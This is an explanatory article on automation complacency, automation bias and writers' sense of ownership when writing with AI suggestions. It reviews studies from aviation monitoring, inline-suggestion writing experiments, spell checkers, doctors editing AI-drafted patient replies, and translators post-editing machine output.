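# Automation complacency in writing with AI suggestions: effects on the text and on the writer's sense of ownership

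## What do automation complacency and ownership mean when the task is writing?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system's output less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, usually because the system has worked well so far. It can set in within minutes when someone writes with AI. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people each wrote a short opinion piece on social media's effects on society. An assistant built on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, suggested text whenever they paused for about two seconds, and they could accept it by pressing tab. One participant read every suggestion in full until the fourth sentence, but by then had begun to believe in the assistant and started "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". Another participant described the same change.

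Leaving the words unread was not necessarily careless, because they may have been fine and little depended on an essay written for a study. Researchers have argued for decades about when trusting a machine becomes trusting it too much. They first studied pilots, and much of their work applies to writing, though some of it fits badly. Writers may also stop feeling that the result is theirs, a concern that rarely comes up in a cockpit.

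### The idea comes from aviation

In their 1976 coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, Charles Billings and colleagues defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can dull vigilance and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Five years later Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gives both definitions and illustrates them with the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit in August 1987, which killed 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had not used the taxi checklist and took off without extending the flaps and slats, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel attributes the crash partly to the crew's complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation.

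Investigators can always find complacency after a crash, but it proved harder to produce in a laboratory. Prinzel recounts a 1989 attempt in which Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants reacted slowly to the early failure and faster to the late one, which is roughly the opposite of what complacency should cause.

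Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that those participants had too little else to do, so they ran two experiments in which 40 people did several tasks at once in a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described in detail what appears to be the first experiment. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while a scripted routine, which would not be called AI today, monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer drifted off centre. The routine usually detected this and reset the pointer. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

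The experimenters varied how consistently the routine caught faults. For one group, it caught the same share in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For another group, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. Everyone did twelve blocks over four sessions, and the routine shut off in the last two blocks.

In the first block the groups did not differ significantly. After that, the group with the changeable routine detected more faults, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80% of those left to it. Detection in the constant group stayed low. It improved when the routine shut off completely, but never reached the other group's level. Both groups had monitored the gauges well by hand, so skill doesn't explain the gap.

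Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose routine missed seven faults in every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose routine missed two. Parasuraman and his colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view of something when they first encounter it and hold that view more firmly after each similar encounter. A machine whose reliability stays constant, even at a mediocre level, gives them no reason to reconsider.

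The other finding from 1993 may matter more for writing. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. They did worse when they also had other work to do. Prinzel describes a 1997 follow-up in which the same group moved the automated task to the centre of the display, and people still missed its failures. Writers may likewise not read text that appears at the cursor, even though it is in the middle of their view.

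Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later connected this work to research on automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than other evidence and so follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists had treated automation bias as a special case of biased decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attention, because people who have a machine's answer look less carefully at everything else. They concluded that automation bias and complacency overlap, and that attention is central to both. They also reported that both experts and beginners show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and in their view neither training nor instructions prevent it.

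### Complacency, bias and over-reliance in a draft

People use "automation complacency" and "ownership" loosely, but it helps to keep them apart when discussing writing. Complacency concerns how much the writer checks. For example, a housing officer sends forty similar letters a week and lets an AI suggest the closing paragraph. The first thirty-nine closings were fine, so she accepts the fortieth after reading only its opening words. If the letter deserved a proper look, she has been complacent, even if the closing is correct.

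Now suppose she does look. The tenancy agreement is open beside the draft and gives the rent due date as the first of the month, while the suggestion has the fifth. She sees both dates and keeps the fifth because she assumes software doesn't get dates wrong. This is automation bias, because she had the evidence and gave it too little weight.

Over-reliance is a decision to accept AI output that the person would have done better to reject, correct or check. Complacency and bias both lead to it, but it can also happen without them. Suppose a new colleague of hers gets a suggested paragraph on notice periods. He reads it twice with care and isn't overawed by the AI, but he has nothing to compare the paragraph with, so he keeps it. The paragraph is out of date, which a call to the legal team would have shown.

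Researchers who plant an error in an AI suggestion and count how many writers keep it are measuring over-reliance. To show complacency, they also need evidence of how much the writers checked, such as how long they spent on the sentence or whether they opened the source, and some idea of how much checking the situation called for.

The literature on automation bias also distinguishes errors of *commission* from errors of *omission*. An error of commission means following bad advice, as when a writer accepts a spelling checker's wrong correction. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when neither the checker nor the writer catches "form" where the writer meant "from". AI suggestions can lead to both. A writer may accept a bad suggestion, or may not notice that a suggested paragraph leaves out an awkward fact, because the paragraph looks complete.

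### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki thought much of the talk about complacency was unfair. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on the word's use in accident investigations, quotes their objection from 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A person with several jobs can't attend to everything, so they ought to look at a reliable gauge only now and then, and will miss some faults even while doing everything right. Checking less is complacent only if it falls below the optimal rate, so an experimenter who hasn't worked out that rate can't tell whether someone is complacent.

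*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. Its developers applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have. But their efficiency improved over time, when complacency should have reduced it.

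The objection is right about the concept and somewhat weakens the original experiment, but most of the 1992 result still holds. The experimenters told participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel, because the gauges would be automated, and also to catch whatever the routine missed. Those instructions don't establish how often it was optimal to check the gauges. Still, the group with the changeable routine caught many more faults with the same instructions and the same average reliability, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups did their manual tasks. It is also hard to see low detection as optimal for people whose routine missed seven of sixteen faults.

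For writing, a little cost-benefit arithmetic makes the objection precise. Checking a suggestion pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the suggestion contains an error, d is the chance that checking finds it, L is what the error costs if it stays in, and c is the cost of checking.

In an invented example, a wrong detail in a work email takes half an hour to sort out afterwards, so L is 1,800 seconds. Looking the detail up takes 20 seconds and catches four errors in five, so c is 20 and d is 0.8. If one suggestion in 50 contains an error, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,800 = 28.8 seconds on average, more than the 20 it takes, so checking is worthwhile. If the rate is one in 200, a check saves only 7.2 seconds on average, and the writer saves time by skipping it. The break-even point is one error in 72 suggestions.

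So a writer who stops looking things up after moving to a better model may be right to do so, but may still have good reason to read each suggested sentence to the end. The rule applies to each check separately, and some checks are quicker than others. Reading the sentence takes perhaps four seconds. If that alone would expose half the errors, it would save an average of 4.5 seconds even at an error rate of one in 200, so it would be just worth doing.

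The error rate, p, is the number writers are most likely to get wrong, because no screen displays it and they have to infer it from experience, which is usually limited. In the opening case, the writer came to trust the suggestions after about four sentences. Even if half of all suggestions were bad, four good ones in a row would occur one time in sixteen. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of one in 72, a writer would need about 215 suggestions in a row without an error, and would have to be able to catch every error. A writer who stops checking also stops learning what p is, and so can't tell from the text if the model gets worse or the topic moves to something it handles badly.

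Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word complacency and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. Under the rule, a writer who fails to perceive the risk has set p too low. A writer who tolerates it has judged that L is small, and may be right. This second description could well fit the people who pressed tab to accept suggestions in a study about social media. If an error there causes a minute of trouble, a 20-second check is worthwhile only when more than two suggestions in five are wrong. The same keystrokes would look reckless in a different text, such as a reference for a former employee.

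### What a writer faces that a pilot does not

A pointer is either off centre or not, but there is often no single right way to write a sentence, and then "error" has no fixed meaning and p has no fixed value. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues received the suggestion that "overall, social media is good for society" and deleted "overall", unsure that the good outweighed the bad. The word would have been fine for somebody else. It was wrong here because this particular writer didn't quite believe it, and no instrument could have detected that. Some of a writer's checking is of this kind and can't be delegated to a proofreader or another program.

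There is also no alarm for a false sentence, whereas there was supposed to be one at Detroit, though it was broken. A language model can phrase a false sentence as well as a true one, and readers tend to take good phrasing as a sign that the content is sound. One of the two participants who gave up reading to the end reported believing the text because its vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic. That trust didn't rest on a record of accuracy. The model was GPT-3, which wrote smoothly about things it got wrong. Models of late 2026 get far fewer things wrong, which lowers p, but they write at least as smoothly when they are wrong.

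A participant in the gauge experiment had ten seconds, but a writer can edit any sentence until the text goes out. An early lapse therefore does little harm if the writer goes back to it, but the option to go back also makes the lapse easy to excuse. Another of the interviewed writers said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." The same person could see that the essay had drifted from a neutral starting position and was content with that. (Whether the suggestions also changed the person's mind by informing it is a separate question from whether the person checked them.) The option to edit lowers L only when the writer uses it, and writers can easily put off checking indefinitely because it never has to be done right away.

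Writing with AI suggestions closely resembles the cockpit task in one respect, because both require people to check automation while doing other demanding work. A writer judges a suggestion while holding the next sentence in mind, much as the participant monitored gauges while steering with a joystick and managing fuel. If the 1993 result also holds for writing, people should miss more errors while composing than while only proofreading. This is a guess based on gauge monitoring, and it needs to be tested in experiments on writing.

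### Inline suggestions, chat drafts and the feeling that a text is "mine"

AI help with writing comes mainly in two forms. An inline suggestion is text that the AI proposes at the cursor as the writer types, and the writer accepts it with a key press. Email programs and word processors work this way, and Bhat and colleagues describe it as the most common way AI suggestions get into people's writing. A chat draft is a whole text that the AI produces on request, which the person can then edit. The size of the suggestion affects what people do with it. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), people answered letters by email with a language model of the GPT-3 generation. Those who got a complete draft finished significantly faster than those who could call up single sentences. They accepted the draft unedited in 31 interactions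 (25.8%) and discarded it to write their own reply in only 2. Those who could call up sentences accepted a little over three per email on average, and used none in 9 interactions. People may have read the drafts they left unedited, so the 25.8% measures acceptance rather than complacency.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is "mine". It differs from legal ownership and from having one's name on the page. A politician can sign a speech, hold every right in it, and still think of it as the speechwriter's. With chat drafts, the person's own words go mostly into the request, and *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that the feeling can depend on details of that request, including its length. Ownership and careful checking need not go together. Someone can check a chat draft line by line, correct two dates, and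 still feel that someone else wrote it. The writers in the social media study, including the two who had stopped reading the suggestions to the end, generally felt in control of what they had written.

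## What does a writer do when a suggestion appears on the screen?

In a study by Bhat and colleagues, only two of the 19 people who wrote about social media said they had stopped reading the suggestions to the end. Most of the others kept reading, and that changed their writing too. When they paused, they decided whether they liked the suggested sentence instead of looking for something to say. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*, in which people judge and elaborate on suggestions rather than start from their own ideas.

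### Composing without an assistant

In 1980 and 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes set out the best-known account of how people write. They divided the work into planning, which includes finding ideas; translating, or putting the ideas into words; and reviewing, or judging and changing the result. The topic and intended reader prompt the writer to search memory for something to say. The writer then puts it into words and decides whether it is good enough.

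Flower and Hayes argued that writers plan, write and revise in no fixed order. A post on Pat Thomson's blog, *the process of writing* (2026), makes the same point: "Planning happens mid-sentence. Revision happens before a word is written." The 1980 model included a component called the monitor to account for differences between writers who plan everything first and those who plan as they go. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) explains that he later removed the monitor, along with planning and revising as separate processes, because writing a plan or revising a paragraph is itself writing and uses the same processes. In his later version, a *proposer* comes up with ideas, a *translator* puts them into words, a *transcriber* gets the words onto the page, and an *evaluator* judges what the other three produce.

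Writers don't follow a fixed order, but in Hayes's model the evaluator normally judges something the writer has already proposed, even if it is only half a thought. An inline suggestion shows the writer a finished sentence while they are still working out what to say, so they get the idea and its wording together and judge them before finishing a proposal of their own. A co-author's comment can do this too, but comments rarely come as often as inline suggestions, which can appear whenever the writer stops typing for two seconds.

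Hayes left the transcriber out of his model of writing until 2001 because researchers assumed that adults write and type automatically. Then he learned of an experiment in which adults found writing in capital letters as burdensome as children find ordinary handwriting, and his own work with a colleague suggested that getting words down competes with the rest of writing for mental resources. That competition is the best argument for autocomplete, because if the software does some of the typing, the writer could have more attention left for thinking.

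### It depends on what the writer already has in mind

Advait Bhat, who led the social media study, had earlier tested whether suggestions only save typing. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), Bhat, Agashe and colleagues asked 14 amateur writers in India, none of them native English speakers, to review two films while talking to themselves. They wrote the first review unaided and the second with suggestions from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model much weaker than GPT-3. The researchers had trained one version further on favourable film reviews and another on hostile ones. A suggestion appeared after a 0.3-second pause, and each press of tab accepted one word.

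Sometimes the suggestions only saved typing, as when a writer typed "per" and let the software finish "perception". Sometimes they supplied wording. One person was about to call a film warm and funny, noticed "heartwarming" in the suggestion, and wrote "funny and heartwarming". They also supplied ideas, even to people who disagreed with them. One writer who disliked a film hadn't mentioned the script before seeing a suggestion that the writing was "also pretty good". The writer rejected that opinion and wrote that the writing was weird.

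The researchers saw people replace their own wording with suggested wording, but never saw anyone replace an idea they already had with a suggested one. Writers who had a sentence ready were hard to influence, and some ignored the suggestions on purpose. Suggestions had much more influence on writers with nothing ready. One, stuck after the first sentence, took what the software offered "because I didn't have anything else in mind".

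The effect of a suggestion depends largely on when it comes. Ordinary autocomplete reacts to a pause, which is often when the writer has nothing ready. Some designers now try to account for timing. The assistant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), for example, infers from a writer's behaviour which of Flower and Hayes's writing processes is under way and chooses its help accordingly.

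### Two seconds to think

In the 2026 study, Bhat's team made the steering easy to see by prompting GPT-3 to suggest either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They randomly assigned each of the 19 writers to one version. Straight afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking and had planned to write. The replay helps people remember, but they can still give neater reasons than they had at the time.

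The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote about the same question. Writers had a favourable assistant in 423 sessions, a critical one in 406, and none in 462. The team used the interviews to decide what to look for in the logs.

Bhat and colleagues divide reactive writing into three stages, starting with *attention capture*. Writers began much as Flower and Hayes would expect. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife's friendships, which had ended in political fights online. When they paused to frame a sentence, a suggestion appeared. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said the husband, a trained writer. He began typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others welcomed the help because they found it easier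 to judge a sentence than to compose one. "It takes more effort for me to come up with it myself," one explained.

Judging the suggestions took up much of the time they saved. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, but they finished in about 249 seconds on average, against 269 for people writing alone, saving only about 7.5% of the time. If accepting text had taken no time and they had written the rest at the usual speed, an essay of the same length would have taken about 186 seconds. The median writer saved slightly more time, about 10%, and accepted 28 words in an essay of 112.

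Some of the missing minute shows up in the logs. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session, and nobody was typing during that time, because suggestions vanished as soon as the writer typed. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the same software would have shown suggestions for only 72 seconds to the people who wrote without them. They attribute the difference, around 40 seconds, to writers judging the suggestions. The logs record only that a person wasn't typing, so this interpretation relies on the interviews, which support it well.

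These writers paid so much attention to the suggestions that they lost their own train of thought, so none of this is complacency in the usual sense. The two who stopped reading suggestions to the end did so only after repeatedly finding that they agreed with them.

### "They weren't wrong"

In the next stage, *agreement-governed inclusion*, the writer decides whether to include the sentence. Most of the people interviewed decided by whether they agreed with it, and many applied an even weaker test. One kept suggestions because "they just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but was given the critical assistant and included its points about fake news, mental health and harassment. This writer said, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

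This writer abandoned a plan, which seems to conflict with the film-review study, where no one was seen to abandon an idea for a suggested one. Both results may hold if writers give up a general intention to be positive more easily than a specific point they are ready to write down. The suggestions also differed. GPT-3 offered whole sentences of plausible argument, while GPT-2 offered fragments of film-review language, one word at a time.

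"Do I agree?" is a quick question and sometimes the right one, especially in an opinion piece, but it is a poor way to find mistakes. Hayes points out that people read differently depending on what they want from a text. A person reading for the gist pays little attention to ambiguity or bad grammar, which an editor would have to catch. Checking for agreement needs little more than the gist, so an invented statistic that supports the writer's side could easily get through. Under the checking rule from the previous section, this check takes little effort but has a low chance of finding the error.

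Bhat and colleagues offer several psychological explanations for why writers set such a low bar for accepting suggestions. One is the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with whatever option someone has already selected for them. One writer said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." The suggestion wasn't strictly a default, since it disappeared unless the writer pressed tab, but it was the only complete sentence available. Another writer talked of deciding whether to "leave it in", as though it were already part of the essay.

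Chat assistants can further encourage writers to accept suggestions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Think Before You Accept* that commercial assistants typically return a long list of revisions and then ask whether to apply them all. The writer can accept everything with one click, but accepting only some of the revisions requires judging and acting on each one.

*Processing fluency* is another explanation. People tend to think better of text that is easy to read, and several writers admired the prose of the suggestions regardless of the position it argued. One said, "The writing is so superior with the assistant, whether it's negative or positive." Writers said in interviews that good prose was a reason they accepted suggestions, but it is unclear how much it mattered because nobody received the same arguments in clumsy sentences.

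A writer may also *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This is often sensible, for example in a short essay for a paid study. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, also attribute over-acceptance to satisficing. They had 149 people in India and the United States write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with suggestions at the cursor from a newer model, GPT-4o. Some first saw a chart of the values the AI supposedly held. Seeing it reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%.

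People seem to have become more selective about suggestions in general, which fits satisficing. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart, so people weren't rejecting only the sentences that offended them. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Either way, how much they accepted depended on more than the suggested sentences themselves.

Some writers also misunderstand where suggestions come from. At least two of the film reviewers believed the software had looked up what people online thought of the film. One of them started out mildly positive, received a run of negative suggestions, and ended up "convinced". Those suggestions came from a model trained on hostile reviews, which the researchers had assigned to that reviewer.

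Writers rejected some suggestions, often for good reasons. In the social media study, people rejected claims about things they hadn't personally experienced, sentences that didn't sound like them, and opinions stronger than their own. Three of the 19 found the assistant constantly intrusive. One disagreed with its stance, and another found it unoriginal. The third, the trained writer, wanted to begin with an overview, but it offered him examples. Some film reviewers were even stricter. One rejected a comment on a film's special effects because the film had none, and another objected to a suggestion about wasting "ticket money" because the pandemic had closed the cinemas.

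Trust in the suggestions could also fall. Two film reviewers expected the suggestions to adapt to what they had written and became less open to them when this didn't happen, which is an appropriate response to an unreliable tool. Bhat and colleagues also proposed in 2022 that suggestions could cause "evaluator fatigue", because they help with ideas, wording and typing but give the writer more to judge. A tired writer might then drop some criteria or accept suggestions to save effort. This could plausibly lead a careful reader to become complacent, but the researchers offered it as an interpretation and didn't measure it.

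### Making the suggestion one's own

Writers often edited a suggested sentence after accepting it, to fit their own voice, opinions and experience. Bhat and colleagues call this *post-hoc personalization*. People shortened sentences, swapped "however" for "but", and changed claims that went too far. They mostly kept the idea, and one described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently".

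Other writers built on the suggestions they had accepted. One accepted two general sentences about social media connecting people, felt that the sentences needed a reason, and added one from personal experience. The writer wrote every word of that reason, and the experience was real. But the writer looked for a memory to support a claim that was already on the page, whereas in the classical account the memory would have come first and led to the claim.

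Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about. Two people who disagreed with their assistants wanted to argue back, and so wrote about the topics the assistants had raised. Counting accepted words doesn't measure this kind of influence.

Bhat and colleagues used the logs to compare the suggestions each person saw with what that person wrote. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to help sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness, bullying, and news and learning. Each suggestion a writer saw on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words on that topic in the finished essay. The writer had typed 1.95 of those words, and about 2.5 came from accepted suggestions.

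They also compared people who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic with people who had seen none. Among those who had seen one, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text they had typed themselves, rather than accepted from a suggestion, were 1.65 times as high. These figures compare odds, not probabilities. If one writer in ten would mention loneliness anyway, the odds are one to nine. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a probability of about 31%, and multiplying them by 1.65 gives about 15%.

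These four figures are correlations, and they may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, since GPT-3 continued whatever the writer had just typed. Someone who begins a sentence about lonely teenagers is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness, and would have written about it anyway. People who write long essays may also pause more, see more suggestions, and write more about everything. The figures don't show how many of the 1.95 words a suggestion caused.

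The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to an assistant at random. Compared with people writing alone, those with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one gave more to global connections, friends and family. Both groups with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than the people writing alone. The writers' own interests can't easily explain these differences, so the assistants very probably changed what the essays were about.

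That comparison includes accepted text, so writers who take a third of their words from a one-sided assistant will produce text that leans its way even if it never affects their own thinking. The evidence that suggestions redirected people's own ideas consists of the correlations and the interviews, in which several writers said this had happened. One said of misinformation and hate speech, "I wouldn't have thought of these things." Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal". They also warn that results from an assistant with a deliberate stance and frequent suggestions may overstate the effects of ordinary software.

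### The power to say no

Almost none of the writers felt that the suggestions had steered them. "If there was something that I didn't agree with, I wouldn't accept it," one said. Another denied that the assistant had influenced the essay, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". A third, who had drifted from a neutral position, said, "I have my free will, I hope."

The writers were right that they could refuse any sentence or change it later, and many did. But they couldn't choose which sentences the assistant offered, so a writer with the critical assistant could honestly approve each point about addiction and bullying and still finish with a one-sided essay they never agreed to write. Being able to edit later makes accepting each suggestion feel less like a decision.

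Even writers working alone don't choose which ideas occur to them. Memory gives them a partial selection, which they judge much as they would judge an assistant's suggestions, so reactive writing can't be bad merely because the writer didn't choose the ideas. But what people remember about social media comes from their own lives and differs from person to person. The assistant gave hundreds of people much the same selection, with a slant that someone else had chosen.

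### Is judging text the lesser part of writing?

Some writing teachers don't see the move from composing to judging as a loss. Abram Anders, at Iowa State University, and Emily Dux Speltz, at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, followed 38 undergraduates through a course on writing with AI in the autumns of 2023 and 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (2026) describes how the students used ChatGPT and other tools of the time. In one exercise, called "Create a Fluent Hallucination", they had to get an AI to produce convincing falsehoods with invented sources, to learn that good prose is little evidence of accuracy.

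One journalism student found that ChatGPT's opening paragraphs ignored the conventions of news writing. The student then explained those conventions to ChatGPT, wrote an opening, and asked for a response, which was more useful. In Hayes's terms, the student proposed the ideas and put them into words, and ChatGPT did some of the evaluating. This reverses the roles that the writer and the system have with an inline suggestion, and it puts the writer's ideas first.

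The study is weaker evidence about thinking than the headline suggests. Anders and Dux Speltz analysed what students wrote about their own experience in a course that taught them to reflect on it, and they don't claim that AI made anyone a better writer. "Demands" is also ambiguous. Writing well with AI may require more thought, but people without such a course won't necessarily give it more. The social media writers would have benefited from more thought, but the software never required it. The two studies are compatible, and the Iowa State one mainly describes what good practice would look like.

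Other evidence from universities also suggests that students limit their use of AI. *College students are writing with AI* (Law, 2026) reports early results from a pilot at Kennesaw State University, where students thought aloud as they worked with generative AI. Many seemed to be working out when and how to use it. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* describes 50 student papers in which only 8.2% of the words were marked as AI-written, although the instructors allowed up to half. More than half of the students in that programme copied no AI text word for word.

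These students were using chat, where the writer has to ask for help. Most of those in the PsyPost report first asked the AI for help with planning and sources, and asked it to compose text only late in the conversation. They were restrained in using its wording, but that is little evidence of where their ideas came from. Judging by the social media logs, people can include suggested topics in sentences they type themselves.

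Judging text takes skill, and people often do it badly without help. Tao and colleagues gave students revision suggestions from GPT-4.1, some of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who also had to write down a reason accepted 41%. Many of the reasons were superficial, and some students didn't know enough about the subject to see what was wrong.

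Part of the skill of judging suggestions may be quick to teach. Hayes recalls that first-year students, when asked to revise an essay, used to correct its spelling and grammar but ignore its organisation. He and David Wallace suspected that the students could do better but misunderstood the task, so they spent eight minutes explaining what experienced revisers do. The revisions improved greatly. Similar instruction might help people who judge suggestions only by whether they agree with them. But Hayes's students were revising text that was already written, and a writer who gets a suggestion mid-thought has to judge it while trying not to lose the thought.

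## Do writers miss errors in text that AI suggests?

Nobody can count the mistakes that the social media writers missed, because an opinion essay has no correct answers to check against. Researchers can count missed mistakes if they plant them, since a seeded error, such as a reversed number or a wrong drug name, has a known correction. Tao and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and their students accepted many of the flawed revisions they were given. Twenty years earlier, people also did badly on a similar test with software that mostly just underlined words.

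### Word's wavy lines

In 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published an experiment in which 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for the other 28. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five errors that it missed, and five correct passages that it underlined. The researchers split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their verbal scores on admissions tests.

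Word's checker helped students with both high and low verbal scores fix the errors it underlined, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. Both groups did worse on the correct passages it underlined than they did without the checker. Without the checker, the stronger students found far more of the errors that Word missed than the weaker students did. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of those errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students.

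The San Mateo Daily Journal gives figures from an earlier report on 33 undergraduates. Those with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals are too high for the fifteen test items described in 2005, so the two sets of results should not be combined, but in both, the better writers lost their advantage when they used the checker. The newspaper quotes one sentence from the letter, "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated "Bales" as a plural and suggested "have", but it did not flag "rolls", which should be "roles".

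The missed errors are the best evidence of complacency here, because Word gave no advice about them to follow and both groups saw the same errors. Galletta and his colleagues thought that students with the checker had stopped looking for errors. The wavy lines may also have drawn their attention elsewhere, which would fit the finding that people monitor automation worse when they have other things to do. The researchers counted errors but didn't measure reading time, so either explanation could be right.

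### Doctors and their drafted replies

In the best-known recent test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to answer 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI draft that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency dismissed as a stomach bug.

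In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error in the AI-generated drafts. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that somebody checked it.

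Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, an error rate of 22%. At that rate, under the checking rule, a one-minute check that catches half the errors is worthwhile whenever missing an error is worse than losing nine minutes. Missing a blood clot is far worse than that. The doctors didn't know the error rate, though, and no real patient was at risk. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, which suggests that they failed to see the danger rather than simply tolerating it.

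Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. That is plausible, but all the doctors saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts, so the study can't test it. Some of the errors were hard to spot for other reasons. A doctor who hasn't kept up with vaccination guidance can read the outdated advice carefully and find nothing wrong. In the blood clot and diabetic emergency cases, the draft's main problem was what it left out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, observes that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

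More encouragingly, the same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors may do better there because they remember what they said and can compare the note with it, whereas a drafted reply gives them an answer before they have worked out their own.

Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project names the model behind the drafts, so it is hard to say how a model of late 2026 would compare. The simulation also supplied a draft for every message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots, many of them with GPT-4, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing. The simulation therefore does not show that two thirds of AI errors in real inboxes reach patients.

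### People who correct machines for a living

Many professional translators correct machine output for a living. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 of them correct translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The translations came from NLLB 3.3B, an openly available translation model. The researchers planted 13 critical errors by, for example, negating a statement, changing a number or corrupting an acronym.

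Eighteen translators who saw highlights on words that might be wrong corrected 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than six who saw plain text. So the translators with plain text had missed some errors that they were able to fix. The size of the gain is uncertain because only three people saw each type of highlight in each language.

Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which is hard to reconcile with the count. Some noticed that some real errors weren't highlighted and went back to checking every sentence, which Galletta's stronger students also needed to do. Sarti and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the text improved, so quick editing isn't necessarily careless.

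Writers also miss errors that nobody planted. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators left 131 of 358 faulty passages unchanged (37%), and language technology specialists left 68 of 353 (19%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the results give no sign that training as a translator helps people catch errors. Journalists can be just as trusting in their own field. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes professionals who filmed AI-written scripts without removing phrases that the AI had made up.

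### What would they have missed without the AI?

Biro's study had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without AI drafts, and some doctors might have mistaken the diabetic emergency for a stomach bug on their own. The miss rate therefore measures how many errors the doctors missed in the drafts, not how many extra errors the drafts caused. Sarti's translators also all corrected machine output, so that experiment can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes translating from scratch.

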